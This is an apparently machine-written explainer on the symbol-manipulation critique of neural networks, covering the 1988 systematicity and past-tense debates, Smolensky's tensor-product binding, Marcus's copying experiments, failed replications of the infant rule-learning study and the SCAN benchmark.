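# The Symbol-Manipulation Critique of Deep Learning and Its Track Record

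## What do the critics say neural networks lack?

The symbol-manipulation critique of deep learning holds that neural networks, the technology behind nearly all of today's AI, lack basic things that thinking requires: variables, explicit rules, and a way to build complex ideas from simple ones. The critics conclude that neural networks cannot reach general intelligence by themselves. The argument began in the 1980s as a dispute within cognitive science over how the human mind works. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published one founding paper, and the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published another. Since 2001 the best-known advocate has been Gary Marcus, a psychologist and now emeritus professor at New York University, who extended the argument to commercial AI.

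### Rules and weights

A symbolic program applies explicit operations to symbols, which are discrete tokens, such as words or numerals, that stand for something. In the rule "for any x, output x x", the letter x is a variable, a placeholder for any item of a certain kind. If a user types in the syllable "ba", the program first links x to "ba", a step called variable binding, and then writes the value of x twice to give "ba ba". If the user types in "blick", which the program has never been given before, it outputs "blick blick". The rule is the same whatever x is, so one line covers an unlimited number of cases. School algebra works the same way. Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, uses the equation y = 3x + 2, where setting x to 3 gives 11. But somebody has to write the rule, and nobody knows how to write one for a job like recognising a face.

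A neural network contains no such line. It consists of simple units, each holding a number, and connections between them, each with a "weight". *On Language and Connectionism* describes a unit as multiplying each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adding up the results and feeding the sum through a fixed function, usually a threshold. To teach a network to read handwritten digits, engineers show it an image of a 7, compare its output with the right answer, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. An algorithm called back-propagation calculates that direction. After enough images, the network can read digits it has never seen. Its knowledge is spread across all the weights, so nobody can point to the place where the rule for 7 is. "Deep" learning uses many layers of units between input and output.

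In 1997, Marcus tried a much easier problem, in which a network had to output whatever number it was given. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, recalls training small networks on even numbers in binary. They copied new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, turning 15 into 14. Even numbers in binary end in 0, so the last output unit had never needed to switch on during training. A program with a variable could not make this mistake. Two decades later, Marcus still regarded the inability to generalise outside the range of the training examples as the main reason to look beyond deep learning.

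Word order is another problem for neural networks. They encode words as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the simplest way to encode a sentence is to add its words' vectors together. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), so "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). But addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. Language is compositional, meaning that the sense of a whole follows from its parts and how they combine, and the sum doesn't record how they combine. To keep that information, the network must bind "cats" to the role of chaser and "dogs" to the role of chased. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Paul Smolensky, one of McCoy's co-authors, published a solution in 1990 that combines each word's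 vector with a vector for its role, but that doesn't settle whether networks learn something similar on their own.

Most of the argument is now about large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from trillions of tokens of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer design, whose attention mechanism lets information at one position in a text direct processing to another position. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, liken this to how a conventional computer looks things up in memory. If they are right, today's networks differ from those critics attacked in 1988 and 2001 on exactly the point that was in dispute.

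Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters (mostly weights), data and computing power while keeping the method largely the same. It drove most progress for about a decade. To make reasoning models, developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, to train an LLM to write out intermediate steps before it answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from this kind of later training and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from size alone. This makes the critics' record harder to judge, because some of their best-known predictions were about size alone.

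### Three things a mind needs

In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) gave the most careful account of what neural networks lack. He split symbol manipulation into three hypotheses and insisted that each could be true or false independently of the others.

1. The mind performs operations over variables. Nobody stores separately that Daffy likes to swim and that Donald likes to swim. People store that ducks like to swim, and "duck" works as a placeholder for any duck, including ones they have yet to meet.
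2. The mind has recursively structured representations, in which a complex idea can itself become part of a larger one. People can tell the book on the table from the table on the book, and can go from "it's raining" to "she knows that it's raining" to "he believes that she knows that it's raining".
3. The mind distinguishes individuals from kinds. Felix is one thing and cats in general are another, so news that Felix has lost an ear should change nothing about cats.

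These are claims about people. In 2001 Marcus was asking how human brains work, and was criticising one family of models, the multilayer perceptrons then popular in psychology. "I am not an anti-connectionist", Marcus wrote in the preface (connectionism is the programme of explaining minds with networks of simple units). By 2025 Marcus was presenting the same three ideas as indispensable to AI. That further claim needs its own argument, since a machine might reach the right answers by some route that humans don't use. Marcus had granted as much in 2018, writing that machines have no need to replicate a mind as error-prone as ours. The argument therefore has to rest on what the tasks require. If a task requires a rule to hold in every instance, then whatever performs it must contain something that functions as a variable. That seems close to undeniable for arithmetic, but much less obvious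 for conversation or recognising faces.

### Four strengths of the claim

"Neural networks can't do symbols" can mean at least four things, and people on both sides switch between them. The distinction matters because refuting a strong version of the claim doesn't refute the weaker ones.

Hardly any of the critics held the boldest version of the critique, that networks cannot represent symbols at all. Marcus noted in 2001 that logical functions like AND and OR are easy to build from neuron-like units, as Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943, and that every multilayer perceptron can in principle represent relationships between variables. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, accepted that a network could run a symbolic system, much as silicon runs software. Pinker and Prince called that possibility implementational connectionism. All of these critics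 opposed eliminative connectionism, the view that networks explain thought without any symbol manipulation. Marcus did claim that the encodings most common in multilayer perceptrons could not support structured knowledge or the difference between an individual, such as Felix, and a kind, such as cats, but this objection applies only to particular designs, and a better design answers it.

A more serious version of the criticism accepts that networks could represent rules but denies that they will learn them from data. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad pressed Pinker and Prince on this point, and their reply appeared in *Harnad .vs. Pinker & Prince on language acquisition/connectionism* (1988), an issue of the early internet newsletter AIList Digest. They said they had never claimed that the networks in question "cannot learn the past tense rule, or anything else, in principle". Their point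 was that one kind of network was the wrong tool for regular verbs and that children do not learn the way it does. Harnad reread their paper and still found it ambiguous, quoting a passage in which they wrote that many aspects of the mind's organisation "cannot be learned in any obvious way". He had a point, because critics are hard to pin down when they imply that networks will never learn something but, when challenged, defend only a claim about one model. Critics continued to do this after 1988.

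The evidence has also changed most on this point. McCoy and colleagues studied seven LLMs not designed to hold symbolic structures and found that such structures closely approximate the models' internal vectors. Replacing the vectors with these approximations left the models' behaviour largely unchanged. The result is awkward for both sides, because the networks learned from data structures that critics doubted they would learn, yet those structures look much like the ones critics said networks would need. Griffiths and colleagues argue more broadly that networks now match people on several of the old tests, though they concede that a misspelling or a change in capitalisation can still alter an LLM's behaviour in unexpected ways.

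Critics also say that neural networks lack reliability. In this version of the critique, networks do learn something rule-like, but it fails without warning. In an interview with Leah Hoffmann, published as *'Not on the Best Path'*, Marcus says that LLMs approximate the function of how humans use language, and that approximating a function is different from learning it because the approximation works near the training examples and breaks down far from them. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, was still making the charge of unreliability on 13 November 2026, though he allowed that there is an argument that things are improving. No single demonstration can settle the dispute, because reliability comes in degrees and people make mistakes too. The acceptable error rate also depends on the job, since 99% accuracy would be remarkable in a doctor's diagnoses but unacceptable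 in a spreadsheet's sums.

In its mildest version, the critique is advice to engineers that neural networks are useful but need to be combined with symbolic systems. Marcus's 2018 paper, which readers tend to remember for its ten complaints, states in its abstract that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" on the way to general intelligence. Near the end Marcus writes, "I don't think that we need to abandon deep learning", and asks the field to treat it as "one tool among many". He proposed joining networks, which are good at perceptual classification, to symbolic systems, which are good at inference, and admitted that symbolic systems alone had often been brittle.

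In 2025 Marcus declared this advice vindicated, arguing that models such as OpenAI's o3 do better when they can run Python code. Systems that combine neural networks with symbol manipulation are called neurosymbolic. If a chatbot that can run code counts as one, the prediction was right, but it was also much safer than the claims that made the critique famous.

### The critics

All eight critics below think that reasoning needs explicit structures, and operations on them that work whatever the content. They differ most in what they want to explain. Four of them wrote about human minds in the 1988 papers, Marcus writes about minds and machines, and the other three write mostly about machines.

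- Jerry Fodor held that people think in a mental language with its own grammar. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sets out, one argument was that a finite stock of concepts can yield endless new thoughts only if rules combine them.
- Zenon Pylyshyn shared that view and put the weight on cognitive architecture, the fixed set of basic operations that a mind has to work with.
- Steven Pinker gave networks half the territory: something like them may well store irregular verbs such as "went", while a rule produces "walked".
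- Alan Prince made the same case from linguistics, and later worked with Smolensky on a theory of grammar that borrowed from neural networks.
- Gary Marcus, once Pinker's doctoral student, has made the widest claims and the most public predictions.
- Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, concentrates on common sense. One question from a review written with Marcus: if you stick a pin into a carrot, is the hole in the carrot or in the pin?
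- Hector Levesque, of the University of Toronto, worries that systems pass tests by cheap tricks, and proposed pronoun puzzles to catch them. (The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big. What is too big?)
- Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, argues that LLMs are good at suggesting plans and bad at checking them, so a separate verifier should do the checking.

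### Timeline

- 1986: David Rumelhart and James McClelland publish a network that learns English past tenses with no explicit rules.
- 1988: Fodor and Pylyshyn, and Pinker and Prince, publish their replies to connectionism.
- 1990: Smolensky publishes a method for encoding symbolic structures in vectors.
- 1998: Marcus publishes the experiments with even and odd numbers.
- 1999: Marcus and colleagues report that seven-month-old infants can pick up an abstract rule in two minutes.
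- 2001: *The Algebraic Mind* appears.
- 2012: An image-recognition network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton sets off the deep learning boom. Marcus writes in *The New Yorker* that deep learning is only part of what intelligent machines need.
- 2017: Google researchers introduce the transformer. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni report that an older type of network still fails tests of systematic composition.
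- 2018: Marcus lists ten limitations of deep learning.
- 2019: Marcus and Davis publish *Rebooting AI*.
- 2020: OpenAI releases GPT-3. Hinton tells the journalist Karen Hao that deep learning will be able to do everything.
- 2022: Marcus publishes "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March. ChatGPT appears in November.
- 2023: OpenAI gives ChatGPT a tool for running Python code.
- 2024: OpenAI releases its first reasoning model, o1.
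- 2025: Reasoning systems from Google and OpenAI solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. Marcus claims vindication for neurosymbolic AI.
- August 2026: McCoy and colleagues report symbolic structure inside seven LLMs.
- November 2026: Marcus writes that generative AI is starting to unravel, mainly on financial grounds.

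## Why did critics in 1988 think networks could not explain thought?

The critics had two arguments, one about a particular network and one about networks in general. Pinker and Prince examined a model that formed English past tenses and listed errors that no adult would make. Fodor and Pylyshyn, who didn't test any model, argued that only structured symbols explain why a person who can think one thought can also think certain others. Most of the complaints about past tenses no longer apply to newer, better networks, but philosophers still disagree about the general argument.

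### The past-tense dispute

Children learning English at first say "came" and "went" correctly. Then they start saying "comed" and "goed", and they add "-ed" to verbs an experimenter has just invented. Later they return to the correct irregular forms but still add "-ed" to new verbs. Many researchers took the middle stage as evidence that the child had found a rule. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland tried to reproduce this sequence with a network that contained no rule.

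Their network had 460 input units, 460 output units and a connection from every input to every output. It could not read sounds in order, so they broke each word into overlapping triples. "Came" became start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. English has too many possible triples to give each one a unit (35 sounds allow 42,875), so each unit stood for a triple of broader features, such as a consonant, then a vowel, then a nasal. The training procedure raised the weights from all the active inputs by one when an output unit was wrongly off, and lowered them by one when it was wrongly on.

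A toy version with eight units on each side shows why this produces the children's sequence. The regular pattern was to copy the input but swap units 7 and 8, and one of the 18 possible inputs was an exception. The researchers first trained the network on the exception and one regular case, and it learned both fairly well as unrelated facts. Then they added the other 16 regular cases. The weights shifted towards the regular pattern, and the network began applying it to the exception, which it had previously got right. After 500 rounds of training, it got nearly every case right.

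The full model behaved the same way. It trained first on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then on 410 more, most of them regular. For about the first 20 rounds after this change, regularised forms of the common irregular verbs were stronger than the correct ones. The trained network could also extend minor patterns to verbs it had not been trained on, producing "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling".

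The network did less well on new regular verbs. In a test of 72 verbs, Rumelhart and McClelland set aside six for which the network gave no clear answer, and counted 60 of the other 66 as correct because the right form was among its answers. Pinker and Prince counted 24 failures on the same test, including those six and every verb for which a wrong form was also strong. Both counts are accurate, but the critics' is closer to what people usually mean by knowing the past tense. The network had no clear answer for "jump" or "pump". It offered "membled" for "mail" (alongside "mailed"), "toureder" for "tour" and "typeded" for "type". Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that young children aren't perfect either, and that those in a classic study gave the regular form for invented verbs only 51% of the time. The critics replied that children get better as they grow up, and that no adult has trouble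 with the past tense of "jump".

Pinker and Prince traced many of these failures to the design. The network had nothing that stood for "any verb stem", so it could not learn to add "-ed" to a stem regardless of its sounds. The triples also obscured similarities between words. "Slit" and "silt" share no triples, although they contain the same four sounds. In the Australian language Oykangand, *albal* means "straight" and *albalbal* means "ramrod straight", but both words break into the same set of triples, so the network could not tell them apart. It could also learn to reverse every word, turning "brag" into "garb", as easily as it could learn to copy them, although no human language has a rule that reverses words.

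Their most damaging point was that children start to over-regularise without the change in input that made the network do so. The network's trainers had abruptly raised the share of regular verbs from 20% to 80%, but in records of three children's speech the share stayed near 50% throughout. Plurals are an even clearer case, because English nouns are overwhelmingly regular, even the common ones, so children never go through a period of hearing mostly irregular plurals. Yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots".

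Thirty years later, Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, tried the task again with a network designed for machine translation. One part reads the sounds of the verb in order, and another writes the past tense one sound at a time while looking back at the input. This design doesn't use the triples, so it avoids the problems they caused. Kirov and Cotterell built no facts about English sounds into the network, and it learned the regular and irregular patterns almost perfectly. They concluded that it overcame most of the 1988 criticisms. They deliberately did not address whether it had learned a "rule", and they could not say whether it handled regular and irregular verbs by separate routes, as Pinker and Prince believed people do.

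The critics' case about accuracy has collapsed, but their doubts that networks handle the past tense the way people do have held up better. In 2019 Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater re-examined the same kind of network in *Are We There Yet?* and found that its answers for invented verbs matched people's less well than an older rule-based model's did. The match also varied from one training run to the next.

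### The argument from systematicity

None of this counts against Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, because they accepted that a network can compute virtually any mapping from inputs to outputs. They wanted to know why people who have one ability also tend to have certain others.

Fodor and Pylyshyn began with productivity, the capacity to produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences. They argued that a finite brain can do this only by building sentences out of reusable parts. A conventional computer can be given more memory and still run the same program, but adding units to a network changes its wiring and so changes what it computes. (A transformer partly escapes this objection, because the same weights process short and long texts.) Connectionists rejected the premise that the capacity is unlimited. Rumelhart and McClelland noted that hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the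 girl hit kissed moved", so perhaps human language has limits. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that everyone can follow "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" and the rest of the nursery rhyme about Jack's house. But they didn't want their case to depend on an unlimited capacity, so they moved to a premise they thought nobody could deny.

That premise is systematicity. Native speakers who understand "John loves the girl" always understand "the girl loves John" too. A traveller who learned English from a phrase book, by contrast, might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that if you can train an animal to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, you can also train it to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. The same holds for reasoning, since nobody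 can infer "John went" from "John and Mary went" and from "John, Mary, Susan and Sally went" but not from "John, Mary and Susan went".

As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Thought is systematic: the ability to think that John loves the girl comes with the ability to think that the girl loves John.
2. The explanation is that the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts, which mean the same in each, and has operations that respond to how the parts fit together.
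3. A network either has structured representations of this kind or lacks them.
4. If it lacks them, nothing in its design ties the two abilities together, and it would be an accident if they always occurred together.
5. If it has them, it is a symbol system that happens to run on a network.
6. So networks either fail to explain thought or explain only how the brain implements a symbol system.

*Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994), which set out to rebut the argument, still described this dilemma as "potentially devastating".

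In 1988, Smolensky disputed the second premise, that parts keep the same meaning wherever they occur, because "coffee" brings different things to mind in "can with coffee" and "man with coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with the example that if turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" changed meaning from one statement to the next, it would be hard to see why the conclusion follows. This reply is good for logic and arithmetic but weaker for ordinary language, and Fodor and Pylyshyn admitted that nobody knows exactly how compositional English is.

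Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, disputed the view of networks behind the fourth premise. Fodor and Pylyshyn had assumed that connectionists avoid structured representations, but several connectionists had already tried to build them. So the two sides' main disagreement couldn't be about whether minds have structured representations. This objection is fair but limited, and it leads directly to the fifth premise and the charge of mere implementation.

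Fodor and Pylyshyn did guess that networks were good for drawing statistical inferences, but they doubted that much of thinking consisted of that. This part of their paper has aged worst. Whatever LLMs turn out to be computing, statistical learning has taken them much further than the two expected.

### Smolensky's tensor products

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that nobody had a serious proposal for representing parts and wholes in a network. Two years later, Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* proposed one. The method represents each role in a sentence by one vector and its filler, what plays that role, by another. To bind a filler to its role, it multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of numbers called an outer product. It then adds the grids together to represent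 the whole sentence.

In this example, the roles are agent = (0.6, 0.8) and patient = (0.8, −0.6), and the fillers are John = (1, 2) and Mary = (3, 1). Adding the fillers gives John + Mary = (4, 3) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". If each filler is first combined with its role by an outer product, the two sentences have different totals. The table uses a slash to separate the top and bottom rows of each grid, and it omits the verb because it is the same in both sentences.

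| Sentence | Agent's grid | Patient's grid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 0.6, 0.8 / 1.2, 1.6 | 2.4, −1.8 / 0.8, −0.6 | 3, −1 / 2, 1 |
| Mary loves John | 1.8, 2.4 / 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, −0.6 / 1.6, −1.2 | 2.6, 1.8 / 2.2, −0.4 |

Multiplying the first sentence's sum by the agent vector, one row at a time, shows who does the loving. The top row gives 3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1, and the bottom row gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The result is (1, 2), which is John. The same multiplication on the second sum gives (3, 1), which is Mary. Multiplying the first sum by the patient vector also gives (3, 1), since Mary is the one John loves.

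This works because the agent vector multiplied by itself gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, which leaves John unchanged, and multiplied by the patient vector gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, which removes Mary. Vectors with both properties are called orthonormal. Penn notes in *Tensor Product "Variable Binding" and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* that a network can also recover fillers under a looser condition, linear independence, if it uses a different learning rule. If there are more roles than numbers in each role vector, neither condition can hold and the fillers start to mix. Adding the verb as a third role would therefore require role vectors of at least three numbers. Nesting one sentence inside another takes even more numbers, because each level multiplies the size of the grid.

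Even so, the method counters the claim that networks cannot bind variables. Both sentences use the same vector for John, so a network that can encode one sentence has everything required to encode the other.

### Fodor and McLaughlin's answer

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990 with two objections. One was that the parts aren't there. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" has to write "John", but the grid 3, −1 / 2, 1 doesn't contain John's vector anywhere. They argued that a part that isn't present can't cause anything, so it can't explain what the system does next. This seems too strict. One multiplication recovers John's vector exactly, and networks constantly multiply by weights and add, so later steps can depend on who the agent was. The experiments in which McCoy and colleagues replaced LLMs' internal vectors with structured approximations also support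 this.

Fodor and McLaughlin's other objection is harder to answer. Smolensky had shown that a network can be systematic, but they asked for an explanation of why minds must be. Nothing about networks requires using the same vector for John in both roles. An engineer could use unrelated vectors for John-as-agent and John-as-patient, and that network might well understand "John loves Mary" without understanding "Mary loves John". If both designs are equally good networks, being a network can't explain why people are systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn had made the same demand in 1988, when they wrote that connectionists could not just stipulate systematicity and had to name a mechanism that enforces it.

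This criticism of Smolensky's paper is right, but symbol systems don't pass the test either. A programmer can easily write a grammar in which "John" may only be a subject. The program will still manipulate symbols, but it will accept "John loves the girl" and reject "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn derived systematicity from grammar only by assuming that "John" and "the girl" belong to the same category, noun phrase. They could reply that a symbol system needs an extra rule to be unsystematic. That is reasonable, but it is a point about how simple or contrived an arrangement is, and a network's training might favour simple arrangements too.

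So the demand is to explain what kind of learner, given what kind of experience, reliably becomes systematic. In 1988 nobody had a good answer for networks, or much of one for symbol systems unless the grammar was innate.

### Systematicity in language models

LLMs have made this a practical question, and some philosophers now think there is a serious reply to the critics. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), argue that the success of LLMs undermines several old assumptions about what networks can do, including assumptions about compositionality, though they want much more evidence about the internal mechanisms. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), by Jacob Russin and colleagues, some of them philosophers, suggests a possible mechanism. Text constantly puts familiar words into new combinations, so a model trained to predict text practices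 learning how to combine words, as well as learning particular combinations. If so, systematicity comes from the training task, and neither an engineer nor evolution has to build it in.

That would be the kind of mechanism Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, but weaker than they wanted, because training makes gaps rarer without ruling them out. That may be enough for a theory of the human mind, since people's abilities might have gaps that nobody has looked for. It is less reassuring to an engineer who needs a system to treat every case alike.

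The charge that networks merely implement symbol systems is also unresolved. *Systematicity redux*, which McLaughlin published in 2009, restates the challenge as explaining systematic thought without implementing Fodor's mental language. If researchers find variable-like structures inside LLMs, a follower of Fodor can say that the networks have merely learned to implement symbols. That would vindicate the 1988 account of what thinking requires. It would be little help to anyone who cites the 1988 paper to show that networks can't think, because Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to a network that implements a symbol system. They didn't expect a network to learn to do so from examples.

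## Can a network learn a rule that holds for items it has never seen?

Whether a network can learn such a rule depends on how it is built and trained. In 1998 Marcus showed that the networks then popular in psychology could not extend even the simplest rule, copying, to a unit that had not been used in training. In 2023 a standard transformer trained on many thousands of small artificial languages learned to apply rules to invented words about as well as adults do. Researchers disagree about whether this result answers the critique. Some rules that are easy to state, such as long multiplication, are still hard for networks to learn from examples alone.

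### The copying test

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, paired each of 15 five-digit binary numbers, all ending in 0, with itself. When Marcus asked adults what should go with 11111, they consistently answered 11111.

The network version used ten-digit binary numbers, with ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units. When Marcus trained it on all 1,024 possible numbers, it learned to copy them, so a network of this size could represent the rule. But after training on even numbers alone, it turned odd numbers into even ones. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference.

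The reason lies in back-propagation's formula for adjusting a weight that leads to an output unit:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending unit

error signal = (target − output) × output × (1 − output)

Suppose the last output unit starts at 0.5. Its target is 0, so the error signal is (0 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.125. If the learning rate is 0.5 and the sending unit's activation is 0.8, the weight falls by 0.05. The output unit's target is never 1, so every later example also pushes its output down, and it learns to always output 0.

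The last input unit has a different problem. Its activation is 0 in every training example, and updates to the weights leading out of it are multiplied by that activation, so those weights keep their random starting values. When the unit switches on, the rest of the network has not learned how to respond to it.

The formula for one output unit also doesn't include the targets or outputs of the other nine, so even if the others have all learned to copy, that doesn't help the tenth. Marcus called this training independence. The output units share the hidden layer, but each must still learn its own weights from that layer.

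More examples of the same kind don't solve the problem. Marcus argued that a network of this type could learn "an X is an X" for 999 words and still fail on the thousandth. Having used a unit before was not enough either. Marcus first taught a network to copy all the numbers, odd and even, and then to reverse the even ones. It did not extend reversal to odd numbers, although copying had already given it experience with the last digit. People, by contrast, have no trouble turning SOC into COS after seeing WXH become HXW and HKX become XKH.

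A network could answer correctly even without having learned a rule. Marcus trained a network on sentences in which John and Bill love Mary and Susan, then gave it "John blickets", with an invented verb. The network predicted both "Mary" and "Susan", as a person might. But after further training on "John blickets Susan", it became less likely to predict "Mary". A person who learns that John blickets Susan has no reason to think that "John blickets Mary" is bad English.

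The proof is sound, but it covers only networks that give separate units to separate items or digits and train each unit's weights independently. A network can copy any number if it holds the whole number in one input unit and connects that unit to one output unit with a weight of 1, or if it moves along the string and handles each digit with the same weight. Marcus knew about both designs and replied, as Fodor and Pylyshyn had, that such networks implement symbol manipulation. He also concluded that the machinery for handling variables must be innate, which the proof does not show.

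The original proof does not apply to the transformer, for a similar reason. The transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, so what it learns about copying a word in one position can help it in others.

### The infant study

In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues reported an experiment testing whether 16 seven-month-old infants could extend a rule to new syllables. Half the infants listened for two minutes to three-syllable "sentences" with an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and half to sentences with an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". Then the researchers played sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", from a speaker beside a flashing light. The infants looked at the light for an average of 9.0 seconds when the pattern was unfamiliar and 6.3 seconds when it was familiar. Fifteen of the 16 looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar.

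A second experiment ruled out certain cues from the sounds of the syllables, and again 15 of 16 infants preferred the unfamiliar pattern. A third compared AAB with ABB, so infants could not succeed just by noticing whether a syllable was repeated. All 16 preferred the unfamiliar pattern. Because the test syllables were new, the infants could not have relied on which syllables had followed which in training. The researchers concluded that infants learn rules over variables.

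Other researchers quickly offered network models of the result. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, counts at least nine in less than a year and sorts them by whether they contain an operation that applies to every instance of a variable. Marcus argued that only the models with such an operation captured what infants do:

- Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman trained a network with an outside teacher that checked whether two syllables were the same. Marcus objected that the teacher was applying the rule.
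- Thomas Shultz used one input unit for each position in the sentence and a number for each syllable, such as 1 for "ga" and 3 for "li". Each unit therefore worked as a variable.
- Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus built two versions of a model. The one that could store syllables and compare them with new ones matched the infants' behaviour, and the one without this ability did not.
- Gerry Altmann and Zoltan Dienes froze some of the weights after training, and their network then learned new sentences faster if they followed the old pattern. This came closest to explaining the result without variables. But Marcus and Shoba Bandi Rao derived a further prediction from the model and found that infants did the opposite.

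These comparisons are useful because they identify which part of each model accounts for its performance. They also depend on the infant result being real, which now looks doubtful.

In 2022, *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants* reported an attempt to copy the original method as closely as possible with 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. The infants did not respond differently to the patterns. Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026), in *ManyBabies 3*, then tested 839 infants aged five to 12 months in 30 laboratories and analysed data from 650. They again found no effect, and their statistical analysis favoured "no difference" over a difference by about 30 to 1. Only one of the 31 samples showed a significant effect on its own. A follow-up, *Stability in Infant Rule‐Learning?*, tested infants twice, six months apart, and found no evidence of rule learning either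 time.

Earlier studies had looked more favourable. Visser and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 91 studies that found an average effect of 0.25 on a standard scale, though the three original experiments had effects between 0.76 and 1.19. But meta-analyses tend to give larger effects than preregistered studies across many laboratories, partly because journals have generally preferred positive results.

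Infants might still learn such rules without showing it in how long they look at a light. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) draw on a decade of similar projects and warn that infant research methods have limitations that larger samples alone cannot fix. Adults can plainly reverse a string of unfamiliar letters, and the failure to replicate does not cast doubt on that. But it removes a well-known piece of evidence that people can learn such rules before they know much language. Marcus relied on that evidence in 2018 to argue that people learn abstract rules from far fewer examples than deep learning needs.

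### The SCAN test

By 2017 networks were translating well between languages, which suggested that they had learned to handle new combinations of words. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested this with an artificial language called SCAN, in which a network must turn a command into a list of actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. SCAN has only six actions and 13 words, but the words form 20,910 commands.

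Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, the standard design for translation before the transformer. Kirov and Cotterell trained the same kind of network on past tenses. Lake and Baroni tried 180 variations and trained each five times from different random starting weights. The table gives the average accuracy of the best variation on each test.

| Test | Training commands | Test commands | Accuracy |
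|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Those that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| New verb | "Jump" by itself, and all commands with other verbs | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

In the random test, one of the best network variations got about 93% of new commands right after training on only 4% of all commands. But the parts of each new command had usually appeared in similar combinations during training.

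In the length test, the networks had seen all the words but had never written such long answers. They might have failed only because they stopped too early, so Lake and Baroni told them the correct length. The best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so stopping too early was a large part of the problem but not all of it.

The new-verb test is closest to the argument about systematicity. The networks learned "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", and learned what "jump" meant, but almost never carried out "jump twice" correctly. When Lake and Baroni instead held out longer commands containing "turn left", the best network got about 90% right. This is probably because turning left is also part of the correct output for commands such as "walk left", so the training data included many examples of that action combined with others.

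*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the failure with "jump" to the networks memorising real biases in their training data. Whenever "jump" appeared in training, the right answer was a single action. Expecting this to continue is reasonable in the same way as expecting a binary number to end in 0 after seeing only numbers that do. The paper's own network, which processed word order separately from word meaning, did much better on the new verb than other recurrent networks, so part of the problem was their design.

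SCAN mattered because it showed that the same kind of network could score almost 100% on one test and almost 0% on another in the same tiny language. Researchers usually held back a random part of their data for testing, and a network could score high on that kind of test yet completely fail to use a new word. Marcus had made this complaint about connectionist models in 1998, and by early 2018 he was citing Lake and Baroni's results as support.

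*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), written in response to SCAN, argued that success on the test does not necessarily require strong generalisation. It also cited work by Adam Liška and colleagues, who trained many identical recurrent networks from different starting weights and found that a small number behaved compositionally. This suggests that ordinary training only occasionally finds a general solution.

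Follow-up experiments gave mixed results. João Loula, Baroni and Lake tested new arrangements of words that the networks already knew how to combine, such as "jump around right". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts that they found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation but still concluded that the networks had not learned to compose. Roberto Dessì and Baroni found that convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, did better than recurrent ones. But the convolutional networks' mistakes followed no clear pattern, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

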